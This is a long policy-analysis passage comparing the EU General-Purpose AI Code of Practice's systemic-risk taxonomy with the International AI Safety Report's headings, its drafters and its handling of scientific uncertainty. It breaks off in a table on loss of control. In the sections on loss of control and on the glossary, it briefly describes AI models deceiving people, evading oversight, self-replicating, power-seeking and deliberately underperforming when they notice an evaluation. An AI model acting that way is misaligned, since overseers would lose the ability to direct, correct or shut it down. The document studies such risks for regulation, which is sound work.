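The drafters did not explain in their opening statements why the named documents no longer accompany the list. Their statement on the final chapter, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, mentions "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints". These phrases could refer to almost anything in the chapter, so readers have to infer the reasons from the texts.

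Legal drafting style explains much of this. In the second draft, the drafters called communicating their motives and reasoning a central priority, and they added boxes describing what they had changed and why. Such explanations are less useful in a text that companies sign and a regulator applies. Much of Section 3.1 described, in the past tense, how the drafters had made their choice, while the references that remain in Measure 2.1 give companies something to do. This difference also explains why the drafters could cite a RAND report in the chapter and still leave out the Report. In December they were using RAND's work to define a level of security, which is hard to do without naming it. Style doesn't explain everything, though, because the coverage criterion was also meant to help companies find further risks, and the drafters could have kept it for that purpose.

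The AI Office had its own reason to want the criterion removed. In a note printed in the second draft, it pointed out that "systemic risk" must mean the same for every provider, including those that do not sign the Code, and suggested that some of the considerations and the list of risks might belong in its own guidelines. A uniform meaning would have been harder to achieve if each signatory could decide which international documents count. In the final text, the AI Office decides which outside initiatives count, which would address this concern. But the list of risks stayed in the Code, so the drafters did not fully follow the suggestion.

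Naming the interim Report also had a practical drawback, since the 2025 edition replaced it about a month after the second draft came out. The drafters wanted the Code to last, and all three drafts proposed referring to regularly updated sources, such as incident databases and risk registers. They could have cited "the latest edition", as lawyers often do with standards, but then a group of scientists outside the EU's control could have changed what the Code requires with each new edition. This may have been more awkward because Yoshua Bengio chaired both the Report and Working Group 3, though nothing in the drafts indicates that anyone raised the issue.

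A more substantive possibility is that the drafters came to rely less on the Report and more on what companies were already doing. The civil society letter and the references to industry practice in the opening statements both suggest this. It would also have been a sensible way to win signatures, because companies are more likely to accept a duty to assess risks that they assess anyway. Yet cyber offence, CBRN weapons, manipulation and loss of control were all on the list in November, before the drafters cited the Report, and were still there in July. The drafters kept these four risks while changing the sources they cited for them, which suggests that none of those sources was the deciding reason for including them.

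## The Code's risk categories compared with those of the assessments

Each of the four specified systemic risks in the Code has a counterpart in every edition of the Report, in recital 110 of the AI Act, in a British government paper of October 2023 and in the safety policy that OpenAI published two months later. The drafters could have taken the topics from any of these, so the overlap is weak evidence that they used the Report. Shared exact phrases, and items that appear in only some of the documents, are better evidence.

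### The final list

Appendix 1 of the final chapter, by Samwald and colleagues, covers the types of systemic risk, their nature, their sources and the four specified systemic risks.

The five types in Appendix 1.1 are risks to public health, to safety, to public security, to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. All five come from Article 3(65), in the same order. The drafters add examples, which a company must draw upon when it compiles its own list of possible risks:

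- major accidents and damage to critical sectors or infrastructure
- harm to public mental health, freedom of expression and information, non-discrimination, or privacy and personal data
- harm to the environment, non-human welfare, economic security or democratic processes
- concentration of power
- illegal, violent, hateful, radicalising or false content, including child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images

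A company has to consider these examples, but it must assess one in full only if it concludes that its model poses a systemic risk of that kind.

Appendix 1.2 helps the company reach that conclusion. Its three "essential characteristics" restate the three conditions of Article 3(65). Its six "contributing characteristics" include whether the risk grows with a model's capabilities and whether it grows with the model's reach. The other four, on speed, chain reactions, irreversibility and the power of a few actors to cause great harm, come from the second draft.

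Appendix 1.3 lists 37 possible sources of risk. Fourteen are capabilities, or things a model can do. Ten are propensities, or ways it tends to behave. The other thirteen are mostly affordances, or what a model's setup and surroundings make possible, such as access to tools or a large number of users. An attack on a power grid could result from a model that can find unknown flaws in software (a capability), tends to disregard legal limits (a propensity) and has access to other computers (an affordance). None of these three is a harm in itself. The Code thus separates harms from their causes, whereas recital 110 mixes them. The recital lists self-replication as a risk in its own right, while the Code lists it as a source of risk.

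Appendix 1.4 defines the four specified systemic risks:

1. **CBRN.** The model enables attacks or accidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons or materials. This includes significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors or significantly increasing the damage they could do, at any stage from design to use.
2. **Loss of control.** People lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The possible causes include misalignment with human intent or values, self-replication, deception, power-seeking and the autonomous creation of other AI models.
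3. **Cyber offence.** The model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure. The wording on barriers and impact is almost the same as for CBRN.
4. **Harmful manipulation.** The model helps someone deliberately distort what people believe or do, whether the targets are whole populations or a few people with important decisions to make. The definition puts particular weight on repeated exchanges with a person and on influence that people cannot reasonably detect.

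### The Report's headings

The table compares the final Code with the risk headings of the interim (Bengio), 2025 (Bengio) and 2026 (Bengio and colleagues) editions. "Compulsory" marks the four specified systemic risks, "example" marks an item in Appendix 1.1, and "source" marks an item in Appendix 1.3.

| Interim edition, May 2024 | 2025 edition | 2026 edition | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
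| Harm to individuals through fake content | Same heading | AI-generated content and criminal activity | Example (false content, abuse material, intimate images) |
| Disinformation and manipulation of public opinion | Manipulation of public opinion | Influence and manipulation | Compulsory |
| Cyber offence | Cyber offence | Cyberattacks | Compulsory |
| Dual use science risks | Biological and chemical attacks | Biological and chemical risks | Compulsory, with radiological and nuclear risks |
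| Risks from product functionality issues | Reliability issues | Reliability challenges | Source |
| Risks from bias and underrepresentation | Bias | No heading | Example and source |
| Loss of control | Loss of control | Loss of control | Compulsory |
| Labour market risks | Labour market risks | Labour market impacts | Not named; "economic security" is an example |
| Global AI divide | Global AI R&D divide | No heading | Not named |
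| Market concentration risks and single points of failure | Market concentration and single points of failure | No heading | Not named; "concentration of power" is an example |
| Risks to the environment | Risks to the environment | No heading | Example |
| Risks to privacy | Risks to privacy | No heading | Example |
| Copyright infringement | Risks of copyright infringement | No heading | Not in this chapter; the Code has a separate copyright chapter |
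| No heading | No heading | Risks to human autonomy | Not named |

The interim and 2025 editions each have 13 risk headings, four of which correspond to compulsory risks in the Code. The 2026 edition has only eight headings, so the share with a compulsory counterpart rose to half, although the Code's list stayed the same. The 2026 edition appeared too late to influence that list, so comparing only this edition with the Code would overstate how closely the list resembled the Report the drafters could read at the time.

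After consultation, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the Report's scope to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They say they wanted to complement other work, including that of a new UN scientific panel, and cite the Bletchley Declaration for the distinction between frontier risks and broader concerns such as fairness and privacy. The new scope is close to the first condition of Article 3(65), which limits systemic risk to risks from the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Report has thus moved closer to the Act's scope, although nothing in the stated reasons suggests that the writers had the Act in mind.

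One difference in the table suggests that the Code drew on a source other than the Report. The 2025 and 2026 headings mention only biological and chemical dangers, whereas the Code adds radiological and nuclear ones. Recital 110 lists all four, as does the Hiroshima list it draws on.

### A stricter test

A match should count as evidence that the drafters used the Report only if it does not also appear in other documents they could have used. Recital 110 is the most obvious of these because the drafters had to work with it. Company safety policies are another likely source, and civil society groups say that the drafters' Explainer cited three such policies.

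In December 2023 OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, which set out how it would test models for dangerous capabilities. The framework tracked four categories: cybersecurity, CBRN threats, persuasion and model autonomy. The first three correspond closely to cyber offence, CBRN and harmful manipulation in the Code. Model autonomy matches loss of control less closely, because autonomy is a capability and loss of control is a possible result of it. But OpenAI had similar concerns, including that models might copy themselves out of its systems or improve themselves.

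A third possible source is the UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper written for the Bletchley summit. Landi (2023) reported on it in *What are the benefits and risks of frontier AI?*, published on 26 October 2023, nearly seven months before the interim Report. The discussion paper sorts risks into societal harms, misuse and loss of control. Its misuse category covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and disinformation and influence operations.

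| Specified systemic risk | Recital 110 | OpenAI, December 2023 | UK paper, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Yes | Yes | Biological and chemical only |
| Cyber offence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control | Yes, as "issues of control" | Partly, as model autonomy | Yes |
| Harmful manipulation | Partly, as disinformation | Yes, as persuasion | Yes |

None of the four risk categories passes the test, because all of them appear in some form in all three rival sources, which are older than the interim Report.

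The OpenAI and UK papers also select particular risks, whereas the interim and 2025 editions of the Report discuss 13 without recommending which ones a developer should test for. OpenAI had already chosen four and shown that a company was willing to assess them. In the UK paper, the sections on misuse and loss of control contain the same four topics as the Code's compulsory list. The section on societal harms covers the quality of public information, labour-market disruption and bias, which are close to the topics that the Code leaves optional. Either paper could therefore have served the Code's drafters as a precedent for treating these four risks separately.

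The drafters did not necessarily copy either of them. They listed six risks in November 2024 and five in December, including discrimination, which was not one of OpenAI's categories. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a separate category in April 2025, but the Code published three months later still included harmful manipulation as a compulsory risk category. The final list therefore matched OpenAI's old policy better than its new one.

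The UK paper and the Report are not independent. Bengio was one of eight outside experts who commented on the UK paper, and three of the others (Paul Christiano, John McDermid and Arvind Narayanan) became senior advisers to the interim Report. The UK government notes that the paper does not represent the reviewers' views. But both documents have a section on "cross-cutting risk factors", and several of their headings match, so the Report may have used the paper as a starting point. Where the Code matches both documents, its drafters could have drawn on either one.

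### Shared wording

Two phrases in the drafts resemble wording in the Report but may not have come from it. In the first draft, published by the EU AI Office, the entry on CBRN weapons begins with "Dual-use science risks", which is also a heading in the interim Report. Recital 110 does not use the expression, and "dual-use science" is unusual enough that the match is probably not a coincidence. However, the UK paper also has a section called "Dual Use Science risks", so the phrase could have come from there and fails the test. It still suggests that whoever wrote the entry knew the vocabulary of the Bletchley summit and the Report as well as that of the Act. The rest of the entry, on the development, design, acquisition and use of weapons, follows the recital and adds a comma missing from it.

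The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists among its additional risks "single points of failures", which arise because a whole system relies on a small number of models. If many hospitals and banks used the same model, one fault could disrupt all of them at once. The interim Report has a heading on market concentration and single points of failure. Recital 110 mentions chain reactions but not reliance on a few models as a cause. The UK paper's section on market concentration deals with competition, consumer choice and surveillance rather than technical failure.

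This is the closest match in wording between the drafts' risk lists and the Report's headings, and it occurs in the version of the Code that names the interim Report as a source. But engineers have long used the phrase, and the drafters had other sources available. The UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* describes two companion papers to the discussion paper, one on security risks up to 2025 and one on the longer-term future, and the second draft cites reports by the OECD and a UN advisory body. Even if the drafters took the phrase from the Report, they used it in a list of optional risks and later removed it, and it does not appear in Appendix 1 of the final Code.

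Between the Code's first and second drafts, the drafters also removed "Dual-use science risks" from the CBRN entry and disinformation from the entry on manipulation. At about the same time, the Report dropped both terms from its headings between the interim and 2025 editions. Writing of the 2025 edition had ended two weeks before the Code's second draft came out, so people who worked on both texts probably knew the new headings by then.

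Both changes have simpler explanations. "Dual-use" is jargon, and the Report had been restructured to make it more relevant to policymakers. The Code's drafters had a legal reason to drop ordinary disinformation, because people can spread it without a frontier model. In the same draft, they also renamed loss of control "loss of human oversight", while the Report kept its heading, so they were not simply matching the Report's terms.

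The last round of changes brought the Code closer to recital 110. Five details in the final text match the recital better than the second draft did:

- "Barriers of entry" in the CBRN definition became "barriers to entry".
- "Operational use" joined the examples of how a model might help in a cyberattack.
- Self-replication joined the possible causes of loss of control.
- "Misalignment with human intent", which had been only a propensity in the second draft, also joined those causes.
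- "Economic stability", in the list of other risks to consider, became "economic security".

Together, these suggest that somebody checked the text against the recital before publication, though any one of them could be a coincidence. Such a check would be normal for a document that companies use to show compliance with the Act. The 2025 edition was available throughout these months, but the changes to the CBRN and cyber definitions can be explained without it.

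### Capabilities linked to loss of control

The Code's list of dangerous capabilities is a better place to look for the Report's influence than its list of broad risks, because recital 110 has little detail on loss of control. The Report's 2025 edition has a section on loss of control, which discusses capabilities that could help an AI system undermine human control. They include planning and acting autonomously, deceiving and persuading people, understanding its own situation, replicating itself, developing other AI systems and carrying out cyberattacks. All of these have a counterpart among the 14 capabilities in Appendix 1.3.1 of the Code.

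The drafters had most of them on paper before the 2025 edition appeared, however. The first draft already lists eight of the 14 in some form:

- offensive cyber capabilities
- CBRN and other weapons capabilities
- persuasion, manipulation and deception
- autonomy
- learning new tasks
- long-term planning
- situational awareness, which the final text calls "self-reasoning"
- self-replication and self-improvement

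The second draft added the automation of AI research. The other five capabilities in the final text are evading human oversight, using tools, processing several kinds of data, controlling physical systems and seriously infringing fundamental rights. All five build on material elsewhere in the second draft, which, for example, listed tool access as an affordance and evading oversight as an example of how people might lose control.

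The interim edition came out early enough to have influenced the first draft, but here too other sources could also have done so. The UK government had named manipulation, cyber offence, and autonomous replication and adaptation as capabilities that a future system might use to reduce human control. It described early signs of manipulation in an online study with 1,500 participants, where people who wrote about a topic with the help of a language model that favoured one view were more likely to adopt that view afterwards. It also said that no system at the time could replicate and adapt autonomously. OpenAI's category of model autonomy partly overlapped with these capabilities.

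The glossary is more likely to show late borrowing, because neither of the first two drafts lists one in its table of contents. Samwald and colleagues define deception there as behaviours that "systematically produce false beliefs in others", including behaviours that help a model evade oversight, such as deliberately underperforming when it notices an evaluation. The 2025 edition describes deception in similar terms and also connects it with evading oversight, while Recital 110 does not mention deception. This match is therefore stronger evidence of borrowing than the shared risk headings, although AI researchers had been defining deception as the systematic creation of false beliefs since at least 2023, and the drafters may have gone directly to that literature.

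In the same example, the Code was also ahead of a later edition. In July 2025, the drafters listed a model's ability to know whether "it is being evaluated" as a possible source of risk. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that models more often distinguish between tests and real use, and included this among the main developments since the previous edition. A company following the Code would already have had to consider the problem.

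### What the Code leaves optional

Several risks that have their own sections in the interim and 2025 editions are not compulsory in the Code. The legal definition explains only some of these omissions well.

**Copyright** is the easiest case because the Code covers it in a separate chapter. Copyright problems also do not depend on high-impact capabilities, since a developer can train a weak model on protected books as easily as a strong one.

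**Environmental harm** also fits the definition badly. A model's energy and water use depends on the computing equipment and how much people use the model, not directly on its capabilities. A more efficient model could have the same capabilities and use half the electricity. The Act separately requires providers to document energy use. The drafters kept environmental harm as an example of systemic risk. It could still be one if a highly capable model caused it in another way, such as by enabling an attack on a chemical plant.

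**The global AI divide**, the gap between countries that can develop advanced AI and countries that cannot, has no counterpart in the Code. This is probably because the second condition of Article 3(65) requires a risk to have a significant impact on the EU market, and much of the harm from this gap would fall on people elsewhere. The gap is more relevant to a scientific panel with members from 30 countries than to an EU compliance document.

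**Fake content** that harms individuals, such as sexual images of real people, is a serious problem, but ordinary image generators can already produce it, so it is hard to call it specific to the most advanced models. The drafters found this difficult. In November they asked participants how the list should treat such images, in December they put them among the additional risks, and in the final text they made them an example.

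**Labour-market disruption**, as explained earlier, is doubtful under the definition but not impossible. "Economic security" leaves a company free to consider it.

Market concentration is a mixed case. A few firms may come to dominate because advanced models are expensive to train, so the risk is connected to frontier models. The UK government also suggested that a leading developer could use its own AI to extend its lead. But the risk comes from the structure of the industry, and a company cannot measure it by testing its model. Single points of failure could meet the second condition if a model were used across the economy, because the definition expressly allows for impact that results from a model's reach. But the risk would also have to meet the first condition, and a model without advanced capabilities could cause the same disruption if enough businesses relied on it.

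The definition explains the omission of **privacy** least well. Privacy is a fundamental right in EU law, so a large-scale violation clearly has the kind of impact the definition requires. Some violations, such as a model repeating an address from its training data, need no advanced capabilities, but a more capable model could piece together a person's identity from scattered posts, or read and summarise the messages of millions of people for a government. The first draft listed "large-scale privacy infringements and surveillance" as a further risk that companies might consider, and the drafters could reasonably have made it compulsory.

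EU data protection law may have made a compulsory privacy category seem unnecessary. In a recital to the final chapter, Samwald and colleagues state that other EU laws complement it. This cannot be the whole reason, because criminal law already prohibits cyberattacks and the use of biological weapons, and the categories covering them are still compulsory. Company practice may also have contributed. OpenAI's four categories did not include privacy, and adapting tests for dangerous capabilities was easier than inventing a method for measuring surveillance would have been.

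### Risks that the Code adds

The Code also contains items for which the Report has no heading, including public mental health, freedom of expression and radicalising content. Some of the propensities are just as far from the Report's main categories, including collusion between AI systems, conflict between them, and "lawlessness", which the drafters define as acting without reasonable regard to the legal duties that a person in a similar situation would have. The Report may discuss these subjects within its sections, so a missing heading does not prove that the drafters took them from elsewhere.

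Non-human welfare is the risk in the Code least likely to have come from the assessments. It is not in recital 110, the Hiroshima list or OpenAI's four categories, and no edition of the Report has a heading for it. The drafters did not define the term, which most naturally refers to animals. The first draft mentions only "environmental resources". The phrase "the environment and non-human welfare" first appears in the second draft, after the drafters had received 354 responses to a survey on the first. A participant's comment is therefore a more likely source than any of the assessments.

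## People who worked on both

Seven of the Code's thirteen drafters appear in the Report's contributor lists. Five of them had worked on the Report before drafting of the Code began and knew the Report well enough to use it. But none of the seven belonged to the working group that wrote the risk taxonomy, so the overlap is weaker evidence about the risk list than it appears.

### The shared names

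The table matches the names the European Commission announced in September 2024 against the contributor lists in Bengio's interim and 2025 editions and the 2026 edition by Bengio and colleagues.

| Drafter | Role on the Code, September 2024 to July 2025 | Interim edition, May 2024 | 2025 edition, January 2025 | 2026 edition, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Chair, Working Group 3 (risk mitigation) | Chair | Chair | Chair |
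| Daniel Privitera | Vice-chair, Working Group 3 | Lead writer | Lead writer | Special adviser to the chair |
| Marietje Schaake | Chair, Working Group 4 (internal governance) | Senior adviser | Senior adviser | Senior adviser |
| Rishi Bommasani | Vice-chair, Working Group 1 (transparency) | Writing group | Writing group | Writing group |
| Nuria Oliver | Co-chair, Working Group 1 (transparency) | Advisory panel, for Spain | Advisory panel, for Spain | Unconfirmed, as the edition does not name panel members |
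| Nitarshan Rajkumar | Vice-chair, Working Group 3 | Not listed | Thanked for support or comments | Not listed |
| Markus Anderljung | Vice-chair, Working Group 4 | Not listed | Not listed | Informal reviewer |

The other six drafters (Alexander Peukert, Céline Castets-Renard, Matthias Samwald, Marta Ziosi, Alexander Zacherl and Anka Reuel) appear in none of the three lists.

Some of these roles involved far more knowledge of the Report than others. Bengio oversaw every edition throughout. In his foreword to the interim edition, he credits the advisory panel with shaping the scope at the start and commenting on the full draft, so Oliver had access to the whole text before publication. Rajkumar appears only in a short list of thanks, and Anderljung was one of dozens of informal reviewers.

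Oliver and Bommasani drafted the Code's transparency chapter, which has no list of risks. Of the five long-standing contributors to the Report, only Bengio, Privitera and Schaake belonged to the groups that produced the Safety and Security chapter.

Two drafters also had links to other documents that the second draft named as examples in its coverage criterion. Schaake, according to her official biography, sat on the UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI, whose interim report is one of the four examples. Anderljung belonged to an OECD expert group on AI futures, the subject of the OECD paper among the examples. His group seems likely to have contributed to that paper. If it did, drafters had ties to the bodies behind three of the four documents. The drafters may have named these documents partly because they already knew them.

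### Before, during and after the drafting

Contributors could have brought findings from the Report into the Code only if they worked on the Report before or during the Code's drafting. All five long-standing contributors had worked on the interim edition before the drafting began. Writing of the 2025 edition continued until 5 December 2024, so they were involved in both projects for just over nine weeks and could have used unpublished material from that edition in the Code's first two drafts.

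Planning for the 2026 edition started before the Code was finished. Privitera advised Bengio on the edition from February to July 2025, the last five months of the Code's drafting, and then became a consultant to the team. The Second Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, from November 2025, lists him as "Interim Lead 2026", which may be another title for the same work. Anderljung's review of the 2026 edition almost certainly came too late to affect the Code.

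Ideas could also have passed from the Code to the Report through the planning work. The narrower scope of the 2026 edition may be an example, although Bengio and colleagues give other reasons for it.

### The group that wrote the taxonomy

The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024), which opened on 30 July, assigned the taxonomy to Working Group 2. The group was to work out the details "based on a proposal by the AI Office". Samwald, an AI researcher at the Medical University of Vienna, chaired the group, with Ziosi and Zacherl as vice-chairs.

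None of the three is on the Report's contributor lists, but Zacherl has an indirect connection. He helped build two teams at the UK AI Safety Institute, which hosted the Report's secretariat. One of the teams evaluated autonomous AI systems. That experience could have informed the Code's list of capabilities linked to loss of control, such as self-replication, even if nobody in the group had read the Report.

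The Report may also have influenced the Code through the AI Office's proposal. Juha Heikkilä, the Commission official on the Report's advisory panel, was working for the AI Office by January 2025, though that does not mean he had anything to do with the proposal. The call is slight evidence against this route. Its only example of the international approaches that the Code should take into account was the Hiroshima Code of Conduct, although the interim Report had been out for two months.

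However, the AI Office planned regular meetings between all the chairs and vice-chairs, and wanted one chair to keep the working groups' drafts consistent. All thirteen chairs and vice-chairs presented the early drafts together, and the nine from Working Groups 2, 3 and 4 signed a joint statement on the final chapter. Bengio, Privitera and Schaake therefore had opportunities to comment on the taxonomy, but the published texts do not show who proposed which entry.

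If the people who worked on both carried material from the Report into the Code, it is more likely to be in the rules on reducing risk than in the risk list. Bengio, Privitera and Rajkumar were responsible for those rules, and the Report's 2025 edition has a long chapter on reducing risk, including how to train more trustworthy models and monitor them in use.

### How the AI Office chose the drafters

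Academics and other independent experts could volunteer as chairs until 25 August 2024, and the AI Office chose among them. It asked for expertise in the subject of at least one working group and experience of similar processes, such as moderating large discussions. Candidates could not have any financial or other interest that could affect their impartiality, and they had to declare any interests related to the Code. According to the European Commission, the selection also considered geographical diversity and gender balance. The AI Office did not pay the drafters.

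Work on the Report would have helped a candidate demonstrate expertise, though it was not one of the criteria. The Commission mentioned it in the biographies of Oliver and Privitera, but not those of Bengio, Bommasani or Schaake.

Some overlap was likely even if the AI Office paid no attention to the Report when choosing people. Both projects needed people who knew the research on advanced AI and could explain it to governments, and there were few such people in 2024. People with similar training may also reach similar conclusions about which risks are serious without relying on a shared document.

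Shared membership shows that several drafters were familiar with the Report, but not that the Report changed the Code. The shared members had their own views, and the Report carries disclaimers against treating its contents as the opinions of its chair, Bengio. If he argued for a strong entry on loss of control, for example, he may have relied on his own research rather than on the Report, which he produced with dozens of other people.

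The people who worked on both also did not make the Code as international as the Report. The Report's advisory panel included nominees from countries such as China, India, Kenya and Brazil, but Oliver was the only panel member among the Code's drafters. Ten of the thirteen drafters came from EU countries, two from Canada and one from the United States.

### Limits on the drafters

The European AI Office described the drafters' main task as synthesising what other participants submitted, so they were not free to write whatever they thought the science supported. A public consultation before the drafting drew almost 430 submissions, which the AI Office intended to use as the basis for the first draft. The AI Office scheduled the first developer workshop for 23 October, before that draft came out (European Commission, *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers*, 2024).

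According to MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet*, criticism of the third draft temporarily halted the process, and providers had another chance to comment before the final version.

The AI Office also promised to involve member states closely throughout. Once the Code was finished, the AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, had to judge whether it was adequate. If it was not, the European Commission could write common rules itself. The Commission reports that it and the Board have since confirmed that the Code is adequate. A drafter who wanted to add a risk because of something in the Report would have needed wording that could pass all of this scrutiny.

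Partnership on AI, a non-profit that took part in the consultation, believes that it changed the risks the Code covers. *Shaping the EU AI Act’s Code of Practice* welcomes the drafters' response to feedback on earlier versions and says that the Code now addresses a wider variety of systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. Partnership on AI submitted recommendations, so it has an interest in presenting the result this way. Still, the feedback could explain the change without any influence from the Report.

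### What the drafters have said about their sources

In their statement on the final chapter, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the drafters do not mention the Report. They say the chapter went through several drafting rounds that incorporated feedback from providers, civil society and independent experts.

The drafters had an obvious opportunity to mention the Report in the same statement, where they warn that it is "nobody's job" at the AI Office to follow developments at the frontier of AI and work out what they mean for the office's work. The Report regularly surveys such developments, but the drafters recommended a new foresight unit without suggesting the Report as a source for it. They may have thought that the AI Office needed its own technical staff to draw practical conclusions, which the Report does not draw. Or the Report's chair and lead writer, both among the nine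 signatories, may not have wanted to advertise their own work. The omission is therefore only weak evidence that the Report mattered little to the drafters.

Bengio has spoken about each project separately. In *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, he compares the Report to the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarises climate science for governments. In the 2026 edition, he says its purpose is to provide evidence for "critical decisions" about general-purpose AI. He evidently wanted policymakers to use the Report, but these statements don't describe how he and his colleagues wrote the Code.

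Bengio's press comments on the Code were mainly about politics and procedure. In February 2025, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the news service MLex, he said the Code should create a level playing field among developers and encourage innovation in AI safety. He also expected heavy pressure on the drafters as the text neared completion. In May, according to Hersey (2025), he called the drafting process "exemplary" and said the drafters should treat a critical letter from the United States as helpful suggestions.

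### Criticism of the drafters

Critics have mostly objected to the drafters' backgrounds and to unequal access to them. The dual roles seem to have attracted little attention.

Three members of the European Parliament made the first complaints before the AI Office had announced the names. They questioned the timing of the appointments and the international expertise of the future chairs, according to Digital Watch's *Academics to shape EU GPAI Code of Practice*. Digital Watch responds that the drafters came from institutions across the globe, but all the institutions in their official biographies are in Europe or North America.

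Another critic thought the drafters were too close to campaigners. The *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a paper in the German parliament's lobby register, describes the working groups as "led by members of civil society" and warns of overly prescriptive rules. The Commission's biographies only partly support this description. Privitera runs an AI policy non-profit and Ziosi founded one, but most of the drafters worked at universities or research institutes, and Zacherl had worked at the AI company DeepMind.

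Two NGOs made nearly the opposite complaint, claiming that large technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages" in the drafting and had used them to weaken the rules for advanced AI (Euronews, 2025). The Commission denied that the companies had more access than others. That is hard to accept as a general statement, because the Commission's own call for participants offered model providers separate workshops. The AI Office justified the workshops by pointing out that providers were the Code's main addressees. Neither this extra access nor shared membership proves that anyone had extra influence.

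One can also reasonably object to the dual roles themselves. In the second draft, the drafters cited the Report as an authority on which risks deserve attention, and several of them had helped produce it. The AI Office's independence rule covered non-financial interests, and experts have an interest in the standing of their own work. But the Report was not the drafters' private project, since 30 governments had nominated people to review it.

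The most direct criticism involving the Report is that the drafters departed from it. In *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), the 5Rights Foundation, the Ada Lovelace Institute and other signatories objected that the third draft made several risks optional, including risks to fundamental rights and from child sexual abuse material. They argued that this broke with an "international consensus" in the Report, and quoted a passage from the 2025 edition that describes several such harms as well established. According to the signatories, the drafters argued that building on safety frameworks already in use would make compliance as easy as possible.

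People who knew the Report well were on both sides of this dispute. Bengio and Privitera, who had led the work on the Report, were among the drafters who presented this version of the Code. The Ada Lovelace Institute and The Future Society, which had both reviewed the Report's 2025 edition before publication, were among the signatories who criticised the version for departing from the Report.

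## How the Code treats risks on which scientists disagree

The Code requires companies to assess several risks whose size researchers still dispute, and leaves each company to judge how large those risks are. The Report describes the same disputes in detail. If the drafters relied closely on it, the Code should at least partly reflect the experts' disagreements and the strength of the evidence.

### Precaution and the evidence dilemma

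The precautionary principle in EU law allows authorities to act against a possible serious harm before science has established it. The first draft of the Code did not mention the principle in its general preamble or in the preambles to its two parts on systemic risk. The principle first appears in recital (j) of the systemic-risk section of the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, with a reference to Article 191 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which covers environmental policy.

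Recital (j) gives the principle special weight where scientific data are too scarce or poor for a complete assessment. In such cases, signatories will consider "the extrapolation of current adoption rates" and research trends when they identify risks. A company should therefore not dismiss a risk just because its current model cannot cause it.

In the final text, Samwald and colleagues kept most of this as recital (g) but weakened it slightly. They dropped the treaty reference and limited the principle to "systemic risks" instead of risks in general. The earlier version had signatories promise to extrapolate, while the final one has them only recognise that extrapolation should play a part. The practical difference is small because recitals impose no duties. Both versions apply extrapolation only to finding risks, so they don't help a company decide how much uncertain risk to accept.

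The 2025 edition of the Report calls a similar problem the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early on thin evidence may impose measures that prove useless or unnecessary. If they wait for better evidence, a sudden jump in capabilities may leave society unprepared. The Report does not favour either course, whereas recital (g) leans towards acting early. The drafters addressed the risk of unnecessary measures in recital (c), on proportionality, which says that the scrutiny of a risk should match its size.

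The resemblance is weak evidence of borrowing, because the precautionary principle has been in the EU treaties since the 1990s and the drafters cited the treaty. The people who worked on both texts could still have had the dilemma in mind in December.

The remedies are also similar. The 2025 edition describes early-warning systems and risk management frameworks that could ease the dilemma. Some trigger safeguards when new evidence of a risk appears, and others require developers to provide evidence of safety before release. The final Code does both. However, the EU AI Office's first draft, published in November 2024, already included "if-then" requirements, severity tiers and forecasts of when a model would become dangerous, so these ideas did not come from the published 2025 edition.

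### How the Code passes uncertainty to developers

A company that signs the Code must assess all four compulsory risks, even where the science is unsettled. It has to reach its own view of each risk and defend that view to the AI Office, which takes several steps.

A company first estimates how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. Under Measure 3.4 of the final chapter, it may express the result in any adequate format, such as a probability distribution, a matrix or a single word like "moderate". In March, the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had required companies to use best efforts to measure the compulsory risks with quantitative indicators, and gave an "X% likelihood of causing €Y in losses" as an example of a result. The looser final rule avoids false precision about events that have never happened, but it makes it harder for the AI Office to compare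 two companies, because one may call a risk "moderate" that the other would call "critical".

The company then decides what level of risk it will accept. For each of the four compulsory risks, Measure 4.1 requires it to define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. For other systemic risks, the company may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

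This rule lets developers avoid part of the scientific dispute. Two developers who disagree about whether AI will ever escape human control can both test whether a model can copy itself to another computer without help. They must still decide how much that ability matters, but they do not first have to agree on the probability of a disaster.

When the company compares its model with the tiers, it must add a safety margin that takes three kinds of uncertainty into account:

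- The risk may grow after the assessment, for example because the model's capabilities improve.
- The assessment may be wrong, for example because the testers did not bring out everything the model can do.
- The safeguards may fail, for example because users find a way around them.

The drafters did not say how large the margin should be, only that it must be appropriate.

Measure 1.1 also requires the company to estimate, for each risk with tiers, when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The company may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on surveys or on forecasts made with other developers. It must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. Before releasing a model, it must also tell the AI Office why the risks are acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that argument would no longer hold.

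The Report would be useful in several of these steps, but the drafters did not ask companies to start from a shared account of the evidence. A cautious company and an optimistic one can therefore draw different conclusions from the same studies and both follow the Code, as long as each gives adequate reasons.

### Loss of control

The interim and 2025 editions both record deep disagreement about how likely a loss of control is. Some experts consider it implausible, some likely, and others unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention. The 2025 edition reports broad agreement that AI systems at the time could not cause it.

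The drafters changed the name and the description of this risk more than once, but none of the versions mentions its likelihood.

| Version | Name | Central description | Words for model behaviour in quotation marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Loss of control | Inability to control powerful autonomous models | "Goal-pursuing", "power-seeking", "colluding" |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Loss of human oversight | Inability to oversee and control powerful autonomous AI, which may threaten public safety | The same three, with "deceive" and "hallucinate" |
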